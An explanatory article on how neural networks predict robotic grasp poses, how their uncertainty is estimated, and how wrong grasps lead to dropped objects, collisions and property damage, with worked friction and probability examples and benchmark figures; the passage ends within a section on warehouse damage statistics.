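# Uncertainty estimation for AI grasp prediction and the risk of property damage from wrong robotic grasps

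## How does an AI system choose where a robot should grip, and what can it be uncertain about?

Robotic grasping means closing a gripper on an object so that a robot can lift it, move it or hand it over. A factory robot can repeat one programmed motion if the same part is always in the same spot. When a robot has to take a mug out of a crowded bin, the mug lies differently each time and other things partly cover it, so software must work out from a camera image where the gripper should close. This step is called grasp prediction, and a neural network now usually does it. Uncertainty estimation means attaching to each prediction a measure of how wrong it might be. A wrong grasp can drop the mug, crush it, or push the gripper into whatever lies beside it. With a usable warning, the robot could look again or leave the mug where it is.

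Picture the mug on its side, with its handle somewhere under a cardboard box and a glass bottle leaning against its rim.

### What the network outputs

A depth camera above the bin records colour and distance for each pixel. Software can turn the distances into a point cloud, a set of points in space on the surfaces visible to the camera. The robot needs a grasp pose based on either the image or the point cloud. A grasp pose is the position and orientation at which the gripper should close, usually with an opening width.

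The older kind of output is an oriented rectangle in the image. In *On the Importance of Label Encoding and Uncertainty Estimation*, Stephan, Aganian and colleagues (2022) describe a network that produces one by predicting a quality value, an angle and a gripper width for every pixel. A search then finds the local peaks in the quality map, and each peak becomes a candidate grasp with the angle and width predicted at that pixel. The height comes from the depth image. On the mug, a peak might sit on the upper edge of the rim, with an angle that puts one finger inside the mug and one outside.

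With a rectangle, the gripper can only approach along the camera's line of sight. A full grasp pose allows other directions, so the gripper could reach the mug from the side, clear of the bottle. *MMGNet* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) represents this pose as g = (R, t, ω), where R is a rotation (three values), t is a position (three coordinates) and ω is the gripper width. The six rotation and position values make this a six-degree-of-freedom, or 6-DoF, grasp. The network first picks points on visible object surfaces. For each point, it scores combinations of approach direction and wrist rotation, keeps the best one, and then predicts how deep the fingers should go and how wide they should open.

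Both kinds of output come with a success score, the network's rating of the grasp. This score is not necessarily a probability. Stephan and colleagues train their network on labels equal to 1.2 minus the lowest friction coefficient at which the grasp would still hold, judged by force closure (the ability of the contacts to resist a push or twist in any direction). A grasp that needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.4 is therefore labeled 0.8, which does not mean it would succeed eight times in ten.

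### Three routes to a grasp

A grasp detector is a network that proposes grasp poses directly from the image or point cloud, without a model of the mug. *GraspGen-X* (Han, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one network generates many candidate poses by refining random ones step by step, and a second network ranks them. A motion planner then discards the poses that the arm cannot reach, or cannot reach without hitting something.

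If the robot already has an exact three-dimensional model of this mug, it can instead estimate where the mug lies and how it is turned, then apply a grasp stored with the model, such as "close on the wall opposite the handle, two centimetres below the rim". The robot shifts and rotates the stored grasp to match the mug. The public datasets for this kind of pose estimation have no grasp labels, as *GraspIT* (2026) points out, so a good result on them does not show that the resulting grasp would hold. Han and colleagues combined the two approaches by estimating the object's pose and feeding the complete model to their detector. They picked up a mustard bottle and a cube without a failure, but averaged over only ten trials.

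The last route suits objects that the robot has no model of and sees only in part. A network predicts the hidden part of the surface from the visible part, which is called shape completion, and the robot plans its grasp on the completed shape. *GraspFoM* (2026) combines reconstruction and grasping in this way for tabletop scenes, and *UNCLE-Grasp* (Mansour, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2026) does so for strawberries behind leaves. For the mug, the network would have to fill in the underside and guess at the handle.

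Some newer robot policies, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and an instruction and output arm motions without an explicit grasp pose that could be scored. Failure detectors for these models have to monitor the motion itself. Han and colleagues judge that such models still do poorly on entirely new robots or tasks without retraining.

### How well current systems do

*GraspBench* (Basit, Poudel and Shafique, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested six systems on the same 540 simulated scenes, which combined four robot arms, five objects and 27 placements. GraspGen, a detector from NVIDIA, did best, successfully lifting the object in 73.1% of scenes, followed by EconomicGrasp at 63.5%. Each scene held only one object and the simulated depth had no noise, so a crowded bin should be harder. The hardest object was a drinking glass, on which GraspGen's success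 rate fell to 38.0% and EconomicGrasp's to 23.1%. The simulated glass was opaque, so the difficulty was probably its shape, and mugs may be hard to grasp for the same reason. *GraspGen* (Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the top-scoring detector, described learned 6-DoF grasping as "still not turnkey".

AnyGrasp, a 2023 detector that other groups often use for comparison, best shows how much a success rate depends on the test. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Grasp Synthesis under Partial Observations* (2026) reports another result for it.

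| Test | Source | AnyGrasp | Best system in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, isolated objects | Han and colleagues | 80.0% | 85.7% (GraspGen-X) |
| Simulation, isolated objects, four arms | Basit and colleagues | 48.0% | 73.1% (GraspGen) |
| Real arm, cluttered shelf | Han and colleagues | 42.9% | 71.4% (GraspGen-X) |
| Simulation, partial views | *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Grasp Synthesis under Partial Observations* | 31.1% | 60.9% (the paper's own method) |

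In three of the four rows, the winning system's own developers ran the test. Basit and colleagues did not test a system of their own, but they also did not include GraspGen-X or MMGNet. Easier tests have produced higher figures. *A Cross-view Fusion Framework for Robust 6-DoF Grasp Pose Estimation* (2026) reports 96% on a real arm, in five scenes of four to six objects and with the help of a second camera view.

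Many papers report no physical lifts for their main result. MMGNet's main result is an average precision of 60.34 on GraspNet-1Billion, the most widely used benchmark for grasp detectors. To compute it, software takes up to fifty of the best-scored grasps in a scene, checks which avoid collisions and would hold at a given friction, and averages the share that pass across several cut-offs and friction levels. According to *GraspIT*, the benchmark's grades correlate only moderately with results on a real robot.

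### Where error enters

Sensor error affects every method, because all of them start from the same camera. Cao and colleagues describe real point clouds as noisy, incomplete and over-smoothed. Mansour and colleagues account for depth noise of 3 to 6 millimetres at their arm's working distances. The wall of a mug is about that thick, so the noise alone can determine whether a finger passes beside the rim or lands on it.

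Model error takes a different form on each route. A detector can give a high score to a bad grasp, sometimes because its training labels were bad. When Stephan and colleagues projected the rectangle labels of GraspNet-1Billion back into 3D space and removed those that collided with something or closed on nothing, only about 15% remained. A detector can also score good grasps too low. *GraRe (2026)* changed only the order in which a robot tried the candidate grasps from three existing detectors, and success on a real arm rose from 68–73% to 87–91%.

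With a known object, the risk is that the robot grips precisely but in the wrong place. An error in a mug's estimated position shifts the grip by the same amount. An error in its estimated angle matters more the farther the grip point is from the mug's centre, so an error of five degrees moves a point six centimetres out by about five millimetres. If the handle is hidden, the estimated angle can also be wrong by half a turn. Shape completion can add a nonexistent handle or omit a real one.

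Execution adds errors that better prediction would not remove. In *T(R,O) Grasp++* (2026), a study of multi-fingered hands in clutter, nearly half of all failures were slips after a valid predicted grasp. Success also depends on the arm, including its reach. In simulations by Basit and colleagues, the same GraspGen detector succeeded in 85.2% of scenes on one robot and 51.9% on another. Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria*, warn that a small height error can drive the arm into the table when it picks up a flat tool. They also note that because their system finds the tool before planning the grasp, detection errors carry over into the grasp plan, and that missing the tool or misplacing the box around it does more harm than mislabeling it.

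### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction about the mug can be unreliable for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, the visible part of the mug may look the same whether the handle points left or right. Training on more mugs would not resolve this, because the image does not show which way it points. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. The mug may have a shape unlike anything in the training set, in which case more training data would help. Aleatoric uncertainty is often called "irreducible", which is true only for a given image, since a second camera on the other side of the bin might show the handle.

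Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, showed how to estimate both with one network. They worked on depth estimation and image labelling, not on grasping, but the method carries over. The same image goes through the network T times, each time with different random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout; an ensemble of separately trained networks can serve the same purpose). Run number t outputs a prediction ŷ_t and also a variance σ̂_t², the run's own estimate of the noise. The total variance of the prediction is then approximately

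$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2-\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\right)^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{\sigma}_t^2$$

The first term is the average of the squared predictions, and the second is the square of the average prediction. Their difference is the epistemic part, which measures how far the runs spread around their mean and is zero when all runs give the same prediction. The third term is the aleatoric part, the average of the noise predicted in each run. The network learns to predict this noise without noise labels, because the training penalty divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance. A higher predicted variance therefore reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the logarithm term.

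Suppose four runs of the network predict that the mug's rim is 90, 94, 94 and 98 millimetres above the bin floor, and each predicts a noise variance of 4 square millimetres. The average of the squared heights is 8,844 and the square of the average height is 8,836, so disagreement between the runs contributes 8 square millimetres of variance and noise contributes 4. The total variance of 12 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 millimetres, and most of the variance comes from what the network has not learned.

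The same split applies to a yes-or-no outcome such as "the grasp holds". If every run gives the mug a success probability of 0.5, all of the variance (0.25) is aleatoric. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, so it doesn't show that 0.16 of the 0.25 now comes from disagreement between runs.

Kendall and Gal checked that the two parts behave as defined. They trained a depth network on Make3D photographs, then tested it on indoor scenes from another dataset, NYUv2. Average epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while aleatoric variance hardly changed (0.485 to 0.461). With only a quarter of the training images, epistemic variance on the original test set was 7.73. They also found that when a network models only one part, its estimate partly makes up for the missing one, so the two are less separate than the formula suggests. Many grasping systems do model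 only one. Mansour and colleagues, for instance, estimate the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. Both terms may miss slips during the lift, since a network trained on geometric labels has no examples of them.

The move from Make3D to NYUv2 is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift also occurs in grasping. Han and colleagues attribute AnyGrasp's fall from 80.0% to 42.9% on the cluttered shelf to its training, which covered clutter only on tabletops. Some of the drop must have another cause, because planning a path is harder on a shelf and their own system also lost 14 points there.

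### From an estimate to a decision

A robot can pick the best of several grasps from a ranking alone, but to decide whether that grasp is good enough to attempt, it needs an estimate of the probability that the grasp will succeed. These estimates are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten grasps rated 0.9 succeed. To test calibration, one sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and compares each bin's success rate with the predicted one. Calibration alone is not enough. A detector that rates every grasp 0.8 and succeeds four times in five is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the mug from an easier target.

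Abstention is the decision not to attempt a grasp, so a robot that can abstain may attempt only some of its targets. The attempt rate is the share of targets it tries to grasp. Success over attempts is the share of attempted grasps that succeed, while overall success is the share of all targets grasped successfully. If a robot meets 100 mugs, attempts 60 and holds 54, its attempt rate is 60%, its success over attempts is 90% and its overall success is 54%. A second robot attempts all 100 and holds 75, so it scores 75% on both success measures. It delivers 21 more mugs than the first robot but has 25 failed grasps instead of six. Whether avoiding those 19 extra failures justifies delivering 21 fewer mugs depends on how serious a failed grasp is. Success over attempts alone doesn't show that the first robot left 40 mugs in the bin, and a robot could reach 100% on that measure by attempting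 a single easy mug.

Papers do not always make the denominator of a success rate clear. Farhad and colleagues report 81.4% success in 70 attempts after excluding those that failed because the system had not detected the tool, so the figure measures the grasping step rather than the whole system. Mansour and colleagues report the share of berries attempted, the success rate per attempt and the share of all berries picked. In simulation, with about 7% of each strawberry hidden, their cautious system succeeded on every grasp it attempted, but it attempted only 28% of the berries. The same pipeline without the uncertainty filters attempted 86% and picked 66% of all berries. The test used 50 berries, so the cautious system made only 14 grasps. A robot that drops nearly one berry in five would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row.

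## How does a wrong grasp position lead to a dropped object or a collision?

With a wrong grasp pose, the fingers may close on the object but fail to hold it, or part of the gripper or arm may hit something it should have missed. An error of a few millimetres can cause either.

### Friction and the two-finger condition

When a gripper lifts a box by pressing on two opposite sides, friction carries the whole weight. A fingertip that presses on a surface can also push along it, but only up to a limit, beyond which it slides. The lecture slides *Multifingered Hand Modeling and Control* write this limit as

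$$\sqrt{f_x^2+f_y^2}\le \mu f_z,\qquad f_z\ge 0$$

Here f_z is the force straight into the surface, f_x and f_y are the forces along it, and μ is the friction coefficient, which depends on both materials. The forces that meet this condition, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone around the line perpendicular to the surface, known as the friction cone. Its half-angle is arctan μ, which is 26.6 degrees when μ is 0.5 and 16.7 degrees when μ is 0.3.

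Two fingers squeezing an object push against each other along the line joining their contacts. The grip holds only if this line lies inside both friction cones. On a box with parallel sides, fingers placed exactly opposite each other meet this condition with any amount of friction, because the line is perpendicular to both surfaces. On a tapered block whose two sides each lean by 20 degrees, the line is 20 degrees off the perpendicular at both contacts, so the grip holds at a friction coefficient of 0.5 but slips at 0.3.

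On a round object, an error in position is enough to break the condition. Suppose two narrow fingers come down over an apple and stop e millimetres too high, so that they touch it above its widest part. The surface at each contact now tilts by an angle whose sine is e divided by the apple's radius r. The grip fails once that angle exceeds arctan μ, so the largest error it can tolerate is

$$e_{\max}=\frac{r\,\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}$$

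For an apple 70 millimetres across, this gives a limit of 15.7 millimetres at a friction coefficient of 0.5 and 10.1 millimetres at 0.3. For a plum 30 millimetres across, the limits are only 6.7 and 4.3 millimetres, about the size of the depth noise that Mansour and colleagues allowed for. Past the limit, squeezing harder does not help, because the fingers push the fruit down and out of the grip.

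### Force closure and the epsilon metric

The two-finger condition is a special case of force closure, the ability to resist a push or twist in any direction. To test for it, one describes each push on the object by a wrench, a list of six numbers that combines the force (three components) with the torque it produces (three more). Course slides for WPI's *RBE 550 Motion Planning* give a procedure in four steps:

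1. Approximate the friction cone at each contact with a small set of wrenches.
2. Pool the wrenches from all contacts as points in a six-dimensional space.
3. Compute the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.
4. Check whether the origin lies inside the hull. If it does, the grasp has force closure.

If the origin is inside, the fingers can produce some wrench in every direction, including opposite to any disturbance. If it is outside or on the surface, they cannot produce a wrench in at least one direction.

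This test gives only a yes or a no. The epsilon metric adds a margin by measuring the distance from the origin to the nearest face of the hull, which is the smallest disturbance that brings the grasp to its stability limit. In a two-dimensional example that ignores torque, two fingers press on a box from left and right with a total of 1 newton between them and a friction coefficient of 0.5. The edges of the two friction cones give the points (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Their hull is a rectangle around the origin, and its nearest sides are 0.5 above and below. Epsilon is therefore 0.5 newtons, and it falls to 0.3 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.3. This grip is weakest in the vertical direction, which is also the direction in which gravity pulls.

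When torques are included, epsilon also depends on how they are scaled relative to forces. Forces and torques have different units, so *Grasp quality measures* (Roa and Suárez, 2014) divides the torque by a length before combining the two. This length can be the object's radius of gyration or the largest distance from its centre of mass to its surface. Epsilon values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same scaling and the same limit on finger force.

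Whether a grasp has force closure also depends on the contact model. A hard contact is a point with friction. A soft contact, such as a rubber pad, can also resist twisting about the line perpendicular to the surface. Two soft contacts can give force closure on a three-dimensional object, but two hard contacts never can, because they cannot stop the object from spinning around the line that joins them.

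Roa and Suárez also review a measure that deals directly with position error. The method assigns each finger a patch of the object's surface, called an independent contact region, so that the grasp has force closure wherever in its patch each finger lands. The size of the smallest patch determines the quality of the grasp. On a box 60 millimetres wide with a friction coefficient of 0.5, two opposing contacts can be up to 30 millimetres out of line without losing force closure, so two facing patches can each be 30 millimetres long. If the planner aims for the middle of each patch, each finger can land up to 15 millimetres off in either direction. The method is hard to apply to irregular three-dimensional objects, because each finger needs two coordinates and the space of possible grasps grows quickly.

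### How much weight a grip can carry

A force-closure grasp resists disturbances only up to a certain size, which depends on how hard the fingers press. If two fingers press with 10 newtons each at a friction coefficient of 0.5, each can carry 5 newtons along the surface, so together they can hold about 1.02 kilograms at rest. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, they can carry 6 newtons in total, or about 0.61 kilograms. If the arm accelerates upward at 2 metres per second squared, the same grip at a coefficient of 0.5 can lift only about 0.85 kilograms.

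All this assumes that the fingers close in line with the centre of mass. A 0.4-kilogram mug weighs 3.9 newtons, which is well within the limit, but if the grip is 3 centimetres to one side, the weight twists the mug around the fingertips with a torque of 0.12 newton-metres. A round, evenly loaded pad can resist a torque of up to two thirds of μ times the pressing force times its radius. With a radius of 5 millimetres, the two pads together resist about 0.033 newton-metres, less than a third of the torque needed to keep the mug from rotating.

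The mug therefore pivots until its centre of mass hangs below the fingers. It may stay in the grip, but its base swings through the space where the bottle stands, and anything inside may spill. To hold the mug level, the robot would have to grip within about 8 millimetres of the centre of mass or press with about 35 newtons per finger. A grip on the rim is usually more than 3 centimetres from the centre of mass, so a mug held there normally pivots. With soft pads, the grip has force closure in both positions, so the yes-or-no test does not distinguish the good position from the bad one.

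### Why the grip force is partly a guess

A robot cannot measure friction, mass or centre of mass from an image. Friction depends on the materials of both the fingertip and the object, and it changes if either is wet, greasy or dusty. A closed carton looks the same whether it is full or empty. Roa and Suárez note that the centre of mass is often hard to determine even when the robot has some model of the object, because the object's density is usually unknown and its full shape may be too.

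To hold an object at rest, each finger must press with a force equal to the object's weight divided by 2μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Suppose a mug weighs 0.3 kilograms empty and 0.7 kilograms full, and μ is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The required force ranges from 2.5 newtons for an empty mug with good friction to 17 newtons for a full, slippery one. A gripper that always pressed with 2.5 newtons would drop most of the mugs, while one that always pressed with 17 newtons would hold every mug in this range but might crush a paper cup of the same shape.

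Some objects can't be held safely at certain positions with any amount of force. To hold a full 0.25-kilogram paper cup by its sides, two fingers must each press with at least 4.1 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.3. If the wall buckles at 4 newtons, the grip will either drop the cup or crush it. Gripping just under the stiff rolled rim might work, because the wall can bear more force there and the rim rests on the fingers. A grasp pose does not include a force, so when a detector proposes the side grip, another part of the system has to check whether any force is safe.

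### How the gripper hits something

A robot hand in the wrong position can collide with the object it is trying to grasp. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Grasp Poses for a High-DOF Gripper Using Neural Networks*, trained a network to output poses for a hand with 25 degrees of freedom. They observed that most of its inaccurate poses had part of the hand inside the object. On a real arm, a finger would press into the object or knock it aside before the hand had closed. To reduce the problem, they sampled points on the hand and added a training penalty equal to the squared depth of each point inside the object.

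A depth camera records only the first surface along each line of sight, so it misses the far side of every object and anything underneath. Software that treats this unseen space as free may send a finger into the hidden handle of a mug, but treating it as occupied rules out almost every grasp, since one finger usually has to go behind the object. *CADGrasp* (2026), a study of multi-fingered grasping in clutter, adds that small changes in hand pose can break the physical constraints of a grasp, which makes it hard to predict a pose directly from a partial view.

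*PartialBiGrasp* (2026) instead trains a network to predict which nearby points lie inside the object, including points the camera did not see, and uses the predictions to refine grasps for two arms. This reduced collisions, but the network was less reliable in the unseen regions, where hidden solid parts are hard to tell from free space. In tests on two real arms with six objects, including a chair, a bucket and a tray, the method succeeded about 72% of the time.

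Shiny and transparent surfaces can be missing from a depth image even when they are in plain view. Most depth cameras measure light that comes back from a surface, but glass lets much of the light through, and polished metal reflects it away from the camera. The affected pixels are empty or give the distance to whatever is behind the surface. If the glass bottle beside the mug leaves no points in the point cloud, software that checks the gripper against the cloud for collisions will treat the bottle's space as free.

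Neighbouring objects can obstruct a grasp because a finger must fit between the target and the next object, with some slack for the gripper's opening. According to *ClutterDexGrasp* (2025), a hand that reaches straight for an object in dense clutter often collides with the objects around it. The usual safeguard is a geometric check, which *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (2026) uses on a Spot robot. The software samples 1,000 candidate grasps, places a model of the gripper at each one, and rejects those where the model overlaps the surrounding point cloud.

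A gripper can also fit in its final pose and still have no clear way to get there. If the mug lies under the edge of the cardboard box, the fingers may fit around the rim while the wrist has to pass through the cardboard. Ansari, Arthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments*, tested how often this kind of problem occurs. They took about 2.7 million grasps from GraspNet-1Billion that hold at a friction of 0.4 or less, then simulated a seven-joint arm to test each one in stages:

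- whether the arm can reach the grasp pose at all
- whether it can reach a waiting position 10 centimetres back
- whether a planner finds a path from the arm's rest position to that waiting position
- whether the straight approach over the last 10 centimetres is clear, checked at 21 points

Only 24.1% of the grasps passed every stage. The rest would have held the object, but the arm could not safely get to them. These failures include collisions, poses beyond the arm's reach, and cases where the planner found no path after 10,000 attempts. A robot with a working planner would reject such grasps without touching anything, but it can still collide with something if a path looks clear in the point cloud and is actually blocked.

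### Clearance and the chance of contact

Clearance is the distance between the gripper and the nearest thing it must not touch. If the position error in that direction follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution around zero, the probability of contact is the share of the distribution that lies beyond the clearance:

$$P(\text{contact}) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here c is the clearance, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, a clearance of 10 millimetres gives a 2.3% chance of contact, and a clearance of 5 millimetres gives a 16% chance.

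| Clearance | σ = 3 mm | σ = 5 mm | σ = 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 4.8% | 16% | 27% |
| 10 mm | 0.04% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 15 mm | under 0.001% | 0.13% | 3.0% |

A few millimetres of extra clearance or a slightly better camera can make contact much less likely. At 10 millimetres of clearance, reducing the standard deviation of the position error from 5 to 3 millimetres makes contact about fifty times less likely. The smallest probabilities are the least reliable, because real errors often include occasional large mistakes that a normal distribution does not capture.

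A finger placed between two objects can hit either one. Suppose the gap between the mug and the bottle is 25 millimetres wide and the finger is 15 millimetres thick. If the robot aims for the centre of the gap, the finger has 5 millimetres of clearance on each side, and with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres in its position error, it hits one of the objects 32% of the time. If the robot aims 3 millimetres closer to the mug, the total chance of a collision rises to 40%, but the chance of hitting the bottle falls from 16% to 5%. Aiming closer to the mug is better if a nudged mug matters much less than a broken bottle.

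Constant errors are worse than random ones of the same size. If a badly calibrated camera shifts every grasp 5 millimetres towards the bottle, a planned clearance of 10 millimetres shrinks to 5, and the chance of contact rises from 2.3% to 16%. Trying again does not help, because the shift is the same each time. Even without the shift, a warehouse would see 23 contacts in every thousand such picks.

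### How GraspNet-1Billion scores a grasp

The benchmark used to score MMGNet, *GraspNet-1Billion* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), checks grasps for both instability and collision without using a robot. Its dataset covers 88 objects in 190 cluttered scenes, with a three-dimensional model of each object and its pose in every image. Software can use these to compute the outcome of any proposed grasp.

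To score a detector, the software first removes near-duplicate grasps, so that one easy object cannot fill the list, and then keeps the fifty with the highest success scores. A grasp counts as correct at a given friction coefficient if part of an object is between the fingers, a simplified model of the gripper does not collide with anything, and the grasp has force closure at that friction. A grasp that would hold the object firmly but collides with a neighbouring object therefore counts as a failure, as does one that closes on nothing.

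Precision at k is the share of correct grasps among the k best-ranked ones. The software averages it over every k from 1 to 50 to get the average precision at one friction level. The final score is the mean over several levels. If a detector proposes only four grasps and only the second is wrong, precision is 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75 for k from 1 to 4, and the average is 0.73. If the same four grasps are ranked with the wrong one first, the average falls to 0.48. This is why *GraRe* could raise the benchmark scores of existing detectors just by reordering their candidates.

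Fang and colleagues originally averaged scores over five friction levels from 0.2 to 1.0. The current official version adds a sixth, 1.2, at which the friction cone has a half-angle of 50 degrees. This level is the easiest to pass, so it raises the average, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The average can also hide weak results at low friction, where an object is more likely to slip from the gripper. *Region-aware Grasp Framework with Normalized Grasp Space for Efficient 6-DoF Grasping* (2024) therefore compares detectors at each level separately.

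To test whether the friction threshold matters, Fang and colleagues ran labelled grasps on a real robot arm, using ten objects and 100 randomly chosen grasps for each setting. Their label is 1.1 minus the lowest friction coefficient at which the grasp still holds. On average, grasps labelled 1 succeeded 96% of the time, those labelled 0.5 succeeded 63% of the time, and those labelled 0.1 succeeded 14% of the time. For a mug, the figures were 96%, 62% and 12%. This is good evidence that grasps which need less friction are safer. However, the robot located the objects using printed markers attached to them, so the test provides little evidence about grasps predicted from a camera image. This may explain why *GraspIT* found only a moderate correlation with real results.

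The score omits other causes of failure by design. Fang and colleagues left out motion planning and collisions with the real gripper and arm because these depend on the robot. The force-closure test uses the grasp, the object's shape and a friction coefficient, but not the object's weight. A grip at the far end of a heavy tool can therefore pass even though the tool would swing or slip when lifted.

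### What happens when colliding grasps are removed

Stephan and colleagues used this scoring to test the benchmark's own rectangle labels, which image-based detectors train on. The dataset's makers had produced these labels by selecting three-dimensional grasps that point along the camera's line of sight and projecting them into the image. A grasp rebuilt from such a rectangle may differ from the original. Stephan and colleagues rebuilt all 879 million grasps and scored them as if a detector had predicted them. The average precision was only 14.53, so a network that reproduced its training labels perfectly would have scored no higher.

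The 15% of labels that survived filtering by Stephan and colleagues scored 80.53. Most of the original labels had therefore trained networks on grasps that would miss or collide. Filtering also left some objects with no labels. To avoid teaching the network that these objects cannot be grasped, the researchers computed the training error only near labelled grasps.

In another experiment, researchers filtered the output of GRConvNet, a trained detector that predicts grasps from depth images. Software compared each predicted grasp with the point cloud and discarded the ones that collided. It did this before duplicates were removed, because otherwise a colliding grasp with a high success score could displace a good one beside it. The detector's score rose from 11.15 to 16.43 on objects absent from the training data and from 23.18 to 29.77 on familiar objects. The check needs almost no extra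 computing time.

The filtered detector still did poorly at low friction, scoring only 6.72 on new objects at a friction of 0.4, compared with 20.27 at 0.8. Part of the low score comes from the benchmark's rules. Filtering left only about 20 grasps per scene, and the benchmark penalises empty places in a detector's top fifty. If all empty places count as failures, a detector with 20 flawless grasps could score at most 76.

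More recent detectors gain less from the same kind of filter. With it, the average score of *FineGrasp* (2025), a detector designed for delicate objects, rose from 53.97 to 55.47 overall and from 27.40 to 28.14 on new objects. *FineGrasp* probably predicts fewer collisions before filtering, although the two tests used different cameras. The filter can catch only collisions with surfaces in the point cloud, so the remaining failures on new objects must be unstable grasps, empty grasps or collisions that the point cloud did not show. The average score does not separate these.

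### Networks that predict collisions

Checking each candidate with a motion planner is slow, especially if no path exists. The planner that Ansari and colleagues used took an average of 67 milliseconds for a grasp the arm could reach and 754 milliseconds for one it could not, because the planner kept searching until it ran out of attempts. Researchers have therefore trained networks to predict the result of this check. *Object Rearrangement Using Learned Implicit Collision Functions* (2020) tested one on 192,000 simulated grasps, and *Simultaneous Semantic and Collision Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Pose Estimation* (2021) built a collision prediction into the grasp detector itself.

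*Collision-Aware Target-Driven Object Grasping in Constrained Environments* (Lou, Yang and Choi, 2021) describes an early system, tested in robot trials, that estimates the probability that the arm can reach a grasp without a collision. For each candidate grasp, the system takes the point cloud of the surroundings, without the target, and shifts and rotates it so that the grasp is at the centre. It divides the space into a grid of 40 × 40 × 40 cubes, called voxels, each 2.5 centimetres wide, and marks which ones contain points. A neural network estimates the probability from this grid. The network learned from 60,000 simulated examples labelled by the simulator's collision checker.

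A separate network estimates the probability that a grasp would be stable. The system multiplies this by the probability that the grasp would be collision-free and carries out the grasp with the highest product. A grasp with a 0.9 chance of being stable and a 0.5 chance of being collision-free scores 0.45, so the system would instead choose one with 0.7 for both, which scores 0.49. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when the camera gives a wrong position, since the same error can both weaken the grip and cause a collision.

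In simulated scenes with objects placed close to the walls of a bin, the planner found a collision-free path for 93.55% of the chosen grasps, and the robot lifted the object in 80.65% of trials. An otherwise similar system that considered only the arm's reach found a path for 26.67% of grasps and lifted the object in 23.33% of trials. On a real arm, the full system averaged 91.40% for finding a path and 80.65% for lifting the object. Each setting had about 31 runs, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap between the two systems is too large to be due to chance. The full system did better mainly because it chose grasps for which a collision-free path existed.

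The grid is too coarse for tight spaces. Each voxel is 2.5 centimetres wide, the same as the gap between the mug and bottle in the earlier example, so the network cannot distinguish 5 millimetres of clearance from 15. Lou and colleagues saw performance drop for this reason when the target stood against a wall.

Ansari and colleagues trained their newer predictors on the reachability labels described above. Their best network works directly from the point cloud, without a voxel grid. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reachable grasp scores higher than a randomly chosen unreachable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new objects in scenes like those used for training, the network reached 0.996 and took 7.4 milliseconds per grasp. It reached 0.993 on familiar objects in more crowded scenes.

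When both the objects and their arrangement were new, the AUROC fell to 0.852, and the network accepted 11.8% of the unreachable grasps, up from 2.9%. If a quarter of all candidates are reachable, about 30% of the grasps it accepts in such scenes are wrong, up from about 8%. The ranking was affected less. In all 18 tests across the crowded and the new scenes, at least one of the five highest-scored grasps was reachable. Rotating the whole scene and the grasp by 180 degrees around the robot should not matter, but it lowered the AUROC to 0.54. The AUROC recovered to 0.990 once the researchers rotated every scene to a standard direction first.

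For these reasons, Ansari and colleagues use the network only to choose which grasps the planner should check. Filtering 5,568 candidates this way reduced planning time from 5,470 to 600 seconds but discarded 7.7% of the reachable grasps. If the network wrongly accepts a grasp, the planner rejects it before the arm moves, so the error wastes time. But the planner uses the same point cloud as the network, so it cannot detect an obstacle that the camera missed.

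Neither network accounts for the size of the position error. Both learned from yes-or-no labels for whether the arm collides if everything is exactly at its position in the data. A grasp that clears the bottle by 5 millimetres has the same label as one that clears it by 30. If the position error has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, the first grasp would hit the bottle about one time in six and the second almost never, yet both could receive a score close to 1.

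## What property can a wrong grasp damage, and when do law and standards count it as harm?

A gripper that hits a glass bottle while reaching for the mug beside it might chip a rim, break the bottle, bend one of its own fingers or soak the other stock in the bin. Public records of damage from AI-chosen grasps are scarce, so there are few figures on how often each happens. A company that breaks its own stock usually has nobody to compensate and little reason to report it publicly. The best evidence comes from engineers who describe their own warehouse robots.

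### The object in the gripper

*Stow* (2025) describes a robot that packs items into fabric shelving in a large e-commerce warehouse. The robot uses two jaws to take each item from a conveyor, makes room on the shelf with a thin metal plank if necessary, and pushes the item in. Human observers checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85,859 | 85.9% |
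| Item not stored, but still safely in the gripper | 9,311 | 9.3% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3,767 | 3.8% |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 819 | 0.8% |
| Damage | 244 | 0.24% |

The robot stored an average of 224 items an hour. At these rates, it would damage an item about every hour and a half and drop nearly ten an hour.

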